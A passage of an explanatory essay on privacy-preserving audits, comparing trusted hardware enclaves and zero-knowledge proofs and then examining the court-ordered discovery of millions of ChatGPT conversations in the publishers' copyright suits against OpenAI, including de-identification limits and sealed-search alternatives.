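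Trask and colleagues admit that this setup still required considerable trust in Google. Some of Google's code for running the model was too hard to rewrite with approved functions, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. They also couldn't rebuild the operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The trial shows that two organisations can bring real secrets into one enclave, but a sceptical regulator would have good reason to ask for more verification. We also learn little about speed from the trial, because Trask and colleagues take their figure of less than 5 per cent overhead from a 2023 NVIDIA article.

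Hospitals may soon be able to use similar systems. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service for testing medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use sensitive data, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Physical attacks and software flaws

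In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's enclaves. According to SecurityWeek, one attack, TEE.fail, worked on the companies' latest enclaves. It also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors, which depends on the enclave in the main processor.

AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel took the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to address.

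For audits, the objection is stronger than the reply. An enclave is useful in an audit because neither side has to trust whoever runs the computer, but that person usually has physical access to it. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers found one of the attacks, warned that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could carry it out without leaving a trace.

The attacks also weaken Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the enclave's guarantees. On a vulnerable chip, the cloud company's staff might not need the manufacturer's help. The Gemini trial used Intel's technology in Google's own data centre, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to tamper with the machine, though nothing suggests that Google did.

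The hospital should run its audit at a cloud company with no interest in the outcome, rather than in its own server room, where it could forge a favourable result, or in the auditor's, where she could read the notes. The auditor should also have the signed report timestamped on the day of the audit. Someone who later stole the chip's key could sign a false report, but they couldn't give it an earlier timestamp.

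Flaws in the enclave's software can be just as serious. WhatsApp uses enclaves to summarise private messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in that system, including eight severe ones that could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. Before sending any notes, the hospital would need a specialist to review the enclave's software.

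### Trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) collects results from older enclaves, which took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary processors to run image models. In the paper's own tests, zero-knowledge proofs took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as running the model. Those models had at most 7,800 weights and ran in a few millionths of a second, so the fixed time needed to make a proof inflated the ratio. The ratio is smaller for large models, but trusted hardware is still much faster than proofs.

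| | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Time for training | 10 to 13% overhead on eight graphics processors | Roughly 1,000 to 11,000 times as long for low-rank fine-tuning |
| Largest model in these training tests | 43 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
| Where the notes go | Often to another company's computer, encrypted | They can stay at the hospital |
| Who can check the result | Anyone with the manufacturer's certificates, if they trust the chip | Anyone with the proof and the public commitments |
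| Whom to trust | The manufacturer, everyone with physical access and the authors of the enclave's software | The authors of the proof software and, in some systems, whoever generated its parameters |

If an enclave fails, an attacker may be able to read a million notes and forge the audit result. A bug in proof software might let the hospital prove something false, but the notes could stay on its own computers. When choosing between the two, the hospital should weigh the risk to patients' privacy as well as the difference in speed.

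The two methods can also work together. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a proof about a model doesn't show that the organisation uses that model. They mention Volkswagen, whose cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. The hospital could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model has some property and an enclave to show that this model writes the emails.

### Chips that rival states could trust

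Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that trusted hardware is poorly suited to checking whether rival states are keeping to agreed limits on AI training in their data centres, because a handful of companies control the designs. A state may suspect that a rival's government has pressured a manufacturer to add a secret weakness or hand over signing keys. Remote attestation can't settle this suspicion, since its reports depend on the manufacturer's own certificates for their credibility.

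One answer is open hardware. Engineers from both states could examine the design and then test randomly chosen chips against it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that open designs would reduce dependence on a few companies, but they estimate that special verification chips of any kind would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install. Open hardware would take longer still, because states would first have to agree on the design. The paper's estimate for a zero-knowledge system is 36 months, but that covers only a prototype.

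States could also run the same audit on chips from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues note that each party could then choose which attestation to believe. But the secret data has to enter every enclave, so one compromised chip is enough to leak it. This may be acceptable for a fact about computing power but is much riskier for model weights.

### Private data in the answers

An enclave keeps the notes secret while the program runs, but the answers can still reveal them. Suppose notes-v4 contains exactly one psychotherapy note, and the hospital lets the auditor ask any yes-or-no question. She asks whether the note is among the first 500,000, then halves the remaining range with each question. Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, she needs at most 20 answers to find its position. If the notes are in order of patient number, she may also learn whose it is.

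Requiring every question to cover several patients doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each count must include at least two people, and the auditor asks how many in each pair have had psychotherapy:

A + B = 1

B + C = 1

A + C = 2

The third answer shows that A and C both have, and together with the first, it shows that B hasn't. With enough overlapping groups, she could work this out for a whole ward.

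The hospital therefore has to limit the questions as well as the answers. Results that look harmless separately can be dangerous when combined, so approving an auditor once isn't enough. Two auditors could also pool their answers, so the limit has to apply to the whole dataset.

An enclave can't easily enforce such a limit by itself. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each user session starts with empty memory so that nothing remains from earlier sessions. A question counter kept only in that memory would reset to zero each time. The hospital could record every question in a tamper-evident log and have the program check the log before it answers. An outsider would hold the log's latest root so that nobody could pass off an old copy of the log as current.

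Adding noise to the answers also helps when the auditor only needs totals. sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) summarises a Google system in which a language model inside an enclave sorts people's use of AI into topics such as "Reminders" and "Business meetings". Only noisy totals leave the enclave, with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1 for each user. Noise is less useful in the search for psychotherapy notes, because it would hide the difference between finding no notes and finding one.

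The hospital could misuse its right to reject questions by blocking any that might embarrass it. The auditor and the hospital should therefore agree on a short list of questions before the audit, and let the ethics board decide on any later additions.

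## Court orders for user conversations

US courts let each side in a lawsuit demand records from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The two sides rarely agree on a short list of questions, and lawyers often work out what to ask by reading the records they receive. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, discovery gave the plaintiffs' lawyers access to millions of private ChatGPT conversations.

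The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar suits. They allege that OpenAI copied their work to train its models and that ChatGPT repeats some of it to users. A federal court in New York handles the cases together. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides disputes over evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein can overturn her decisions if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law.

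### Keeping chats that users had deleted

The publishers feared that they lost evidence whenever a user deleted a chat. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Judge Wang's order of 13 May, describes how OpenAI opposed a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" at a hearing in January 2025, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws. Wang nevertheless told OpenAI to keep, from then on, all the chat logs it would otherwise delete.

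Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This inference is a weak reason to keep every chat, since people delete chats for many other reasons and a random sample could have tested it. The publishers' expert estimated that 1 to 6 in 100,000 chats contain the publishers' work. At that rate, a sample of 10 million deleted chats would include 100 to 600 relevant ones, enough for a rough comparison with the chats users kept.

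The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports an exception to this for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025, because of a lawsuit to which the user is not a party.

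### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

OpenAI has tens of billions of chats. It compresses older ones for storage and must decompress them before anyone can search their text, so OpenAI and the publishers negotiated over a sample. According to a December filing by OpenAI (2025), the publishers proposed 1.4 billion chats in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million in August but reserved the right to ask for more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business and education accounts.

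The sample size matters because copying is rare. At the expert's rates, 20 million chats would include between 200 and 1,200 that contain the publishers' work. At the low end, the count could easily be 28 higher or lower by chance, a margin of 14 per cent. At the same rate, 120 million chats would be expected to include 1,200, with a margin of about 6 per cent.

In October the publishers asked for all 20 million chats. OpenAI refused and offered to search them instead. It would use keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that a chat shares with an article, and hand over the matches. For the other chats it would provide only labels from classifiers, programs that sort chats by topic or purpose. The publishers said OpenAI was breaking an agreement to hand over the whole sample, which OpenAI denied making.

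In its first appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. This follows from the expert's estimate of 1,200 chats, which is 0.006 per cent of the 20 million, but that estimate counts only chats that contain the publishers' work. In a letter to Wang, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) denied conceding that the rest were irrelevant. They cited OpenAI's research, which suggests that people use 14 to 24 per cent of chats to look for information about subjects like current events, products and recipes. OpenAI (2025) replied that asking how to poach an egg doesn't make a chat relevant to the case. But the publishers also publish recipes, so such a chat may be relevant if ChatGPT is replacing their websites.

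### Why the court wanted the whole sample

On 7 November 2025, Wang, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million chats. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the existing protections were inadequate, and cited a case in which music publishers had received 5 million records from Anthropic. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered those records voluntarily.

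Wang gave a fuller explanation in December, when she refused to reconsider. Chats that copy nothing can still be evidence about fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI's defence relies partly on the many uses of ChatGPT that are unrelated to the publishers' work, and the publishers can test that defence only by examining those uses. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that the full range of chats could also show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals. A reader who asks ChatGPT for the day's news may not visit the newspaper's website, even if the answer doesn't copy a single sentence.

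The publishers also had good reason not to leave the search to OpenAI. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that when one party controls the search tools and decides what counts as a match, the other may not be able to check for omissions or test a different theory. The publishers also argued that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy. OpenAI answered that the parties had already negotiated search terms for other evidence.

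Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, holding that no authority required her to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeal ruling that stopped a regulator from receiving thousands of wiretapped calls without a filter for relevance. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* quotes Stein's answer that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, so their privacy interests were weaker than those of people whose calls were secretly recorded. This difference is real, but the users had not chosen to share their conversations with a newspaper's lawyers.

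Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complains that nobody notified the users or gave them a say. (It counts 20 million people, but the sample contains 20 million conversations, and one person may have had several.) Unlike the users, the Times had lawyers in the case to protect its own chats. When OpenAI asked for 82,150 of them, the Times objected to the burden and invoked reporters' privilege, and Wang refused to order their release.

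### The three safeguards

Both judges relied on the smaller sample, de-identification and a protective order. The sample of twenty million chats was at most about one in a thousand of OpenAI's total, so any particular chat was unlikely to be included, but the small sample size doesn't protect the people whose chats are in it.

A protective order restricts who may see evidence and what they may do with it. OpenAI can mark the chats "Confidential" or "Attorneys' Eyes Only", which limits them to readers who have accepted strict confidentiality rules. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says its access controls are also meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant. A court can punish anyone who breaks a protective order, but the order doesn't stop permitted readers from learning users' private information, and it can't undo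 a leak. Wang also told OpenAI to give the same sample to the authors' lawyers, which increased the number of readers.

De-identification software removes details that identify people, but it can easily remove a newspaper's name too. OpenAI delivered the first version of the sample on 15 December 2025 with 19 billion redactions. At a hearing in January, Wang mentioned 15.4 million logs, which would average more than 1,200 redactions each, and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version a week later. In a later motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) say this version still hides many of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search for their work.

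### More logs and a motion for sanctions

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats. The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), also told the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the chats. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). With the first sample, they bring the total to 108 million, close to the 120 million that OpenAI had resisted, so the first safeguard is now much weaker than when Stein approved it.

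The publishers asked the court in July to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it told the court it couldn't easily search its chats, although it had collected and de-identified 78 million of them by June 2023 and had built tools to search them. They also say it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, and that it replaced more than 1.7 million chats in the sample because of deletions and processing errors. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample in its defence and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying of their work.

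OpenAI disputes this account. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI's chronology of the lawsuit, which runs to the end of October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion. If the allegations are true, the publishers were right not to rely on a search that OpenAI ran by itself.

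### What remains after the names are gone

OpenAI told Wang that its original process wasn't designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. The Decoder reports that the chats are unstructured and often longer than 5,000 words, so a single chat can contain a lot of such information.

Suppose patient 448213 pastes her discharge summary into ChatGPT and asks for advice. The software removes her name, patient number, address and phone number. The chat might still contain this:

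> I play the organ in our village church and my sister runs the primary school. I've just started HIV treatment. What should I tell the choir about my hospital stay?

Anyone from the village would recognise her. A stranger who suspected which region she lived in could look for church websites that name an organist with a sister at the local school. The chat also exposes her sister, who may never have used ChatGPT.

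People have known about this risk since at least 2006, when AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names and two Times reporters identified one of the users from her queries. In its appeal, OpenAI used this example against the Times. Identifying her took skilled reporters, but language models can now do much of that work.

In early 2026, Tianshi Li used ordinary language models with web search to study interviews that Anthropic had published without the participants' names. Li linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published research, in some cases identifying the person. Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested how well language models could match pseudonymous online accounts. Their methods found up to 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches they reported were correct. The best method without a language model found almost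 none.

These studies show that removing names is poor protection against a reader who has a language model and internet access. They don't measure how many ChatGPT users such a reader could identify. Scientists and people who post online leave public writing to compare with, and many ChatGPT users leave much less. A single chat may also reveal less than a long posting history.

### Applying the EDPB's tests

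In July 2026, the EDPB published draft guidelines on when data is anonymous. They don't bind a court in New York, but they provide a stricter test than whether the names are gone. Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) summarises the three questions they ask, which the patient's chat answers badly:

| Question | The patient's chat without her name |
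|---|---|
| Can someone isolate an individual in the data? | Yes. The combination of organ, school and treatment probably fits only her. |
| Can someone link the record to other information? | Yes. The church's website may name its organist. |
| Can someone infer information about an individual? | Yes. Whoever recognises her learns that she has HIV. |

A yes to any of these calls for further analysis but doesn't automatically make the data personal. Under the draft's "contextual" approach, the answer depends on who holds the data and what they could reasonably be expected to do with it. If the publishers' experts worked on a locked computer without internet access and had promised not to identify anyone, a regulator might accept that many of the chats were anonymous in the experts' hands. The patient's chat would still be difficult to judge, since an expert might know her. The same chats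 would remain personal data for OpenAI as long as it kept the originals.

Under the "simplified" approach, these differences don't matter, and a chat passes the test only if nobody with access to all relevant information could identify the person. The patient's chat fails, as would most long personal conversations. The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, so the final version may differ.

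Wang's first order called the chats "anonymized" and OpenAI's de-identification "exhaustive", but neither word fits the process OpenAI described. The later redactions removed more but made the data useless to the publishers. In free text, the details that identify a person are often needed to understand the conversation.

### Searching without reading everything

Reading 20 million chats at one a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would take one person about 167 years, so software will do most of the reviewing. The court could therefore have let the publishers' programs examine every chat while people read only a few.

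| Method | Which chats the publishers' side can read | Can it change its questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the de-identified sample | All of them | Yes |
| OpenAI runs the search | The matches | Only with OpenAI's help |
| OpenAI runs the search and proves it in zero knowledge | The matches | Each new question needs a new proof |
| The publishers' program runs in a sealed environment | The matches, up to a limit | Yes |

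A zero-knowledge proof works well for a fixed statement. OpenAI could commit to the 20 million chats and prove that exactly 640 of them share a run of 12 words with a given list of articles. The publishers would know that OpenAI hadn't hidden any matches. But after reading 50 of the matches, they might notice that ChatGPT often turns an article into a list of short points that share no run of 12 words with it. To find those chats, they would need a new search and a new proof. Some of their questions can't be turned into exact statements. A proof could show that a classifier labelled 3 million chats "replaces a news article", but not that the labels were right.

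A sealed environment, like the trusted hardware described for audits, suits open-ended questions better. The publishers could write a program, run it over every chat and change it after seeing the results. OpenAI wouldn't need to see the search terms, which addresses the concern about legal strategy. For questions about the market, the program could release only totals. If 14 per cent of the chats sought information, the total would be 2.8 million. Adding enough random noise to hide any one person's chats would hardly change that total.

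The environment would have to limit how many chats could leave it. Otherwise, a program could label every chat a match and export them all. A limit of 2,000 would leave room for the 1,200 expected matches and some mistakes. A neutral court-appointed expert could read the exported chats first and hold back any that were clearly irrelevant.

Finding out what the search had missed would be harder. If the neutral expert read 3,000 randomly chosen chats from the rest and found no copying, the court could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand contained any. But with 20 million chats, that could still leave almost 20,000 with copying, far more than the 1,200 that the publishers expect to find in total. A better test would be to add 1,000 invented chats that copy or paraphrase articles and count how many the program finds.

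The two sides have already tried a controlled environment for OpenAI's training data, with poor results. The publishers' lawyers and experts had to work on OpenAI's computers in a room in San Francisco. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results. OpenAI says the publishers had asked for the change that caused this and that no data was lost. A third party should therefore run the computers. The publishers themselves asked for a "remotely accessible and secure environment" for the chats, but they wanted their team to be able to open any chat in it.

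Nobody had offered the court a tested system of this kind in November 2025, and the first double-blind AI evaluation with real secrets was still months away. But Wang had told the two sides to keep discussing further ways to protect users. They could have tried a sealed search on the first 20 million chats. If it failed, the publishers could have asked for more access.

None of these methods would recover a chat that OpenAI had deleted, or fully protect a user whose chat contained an article. The publishers would have to read that chat to build their case, and might want to show it to a jury. A court could hide the user's name and remove unrelated passages, but if she had pasted in the article to ask how it applied to her own illness, the same sentence could contain both the evidence and her medical details.
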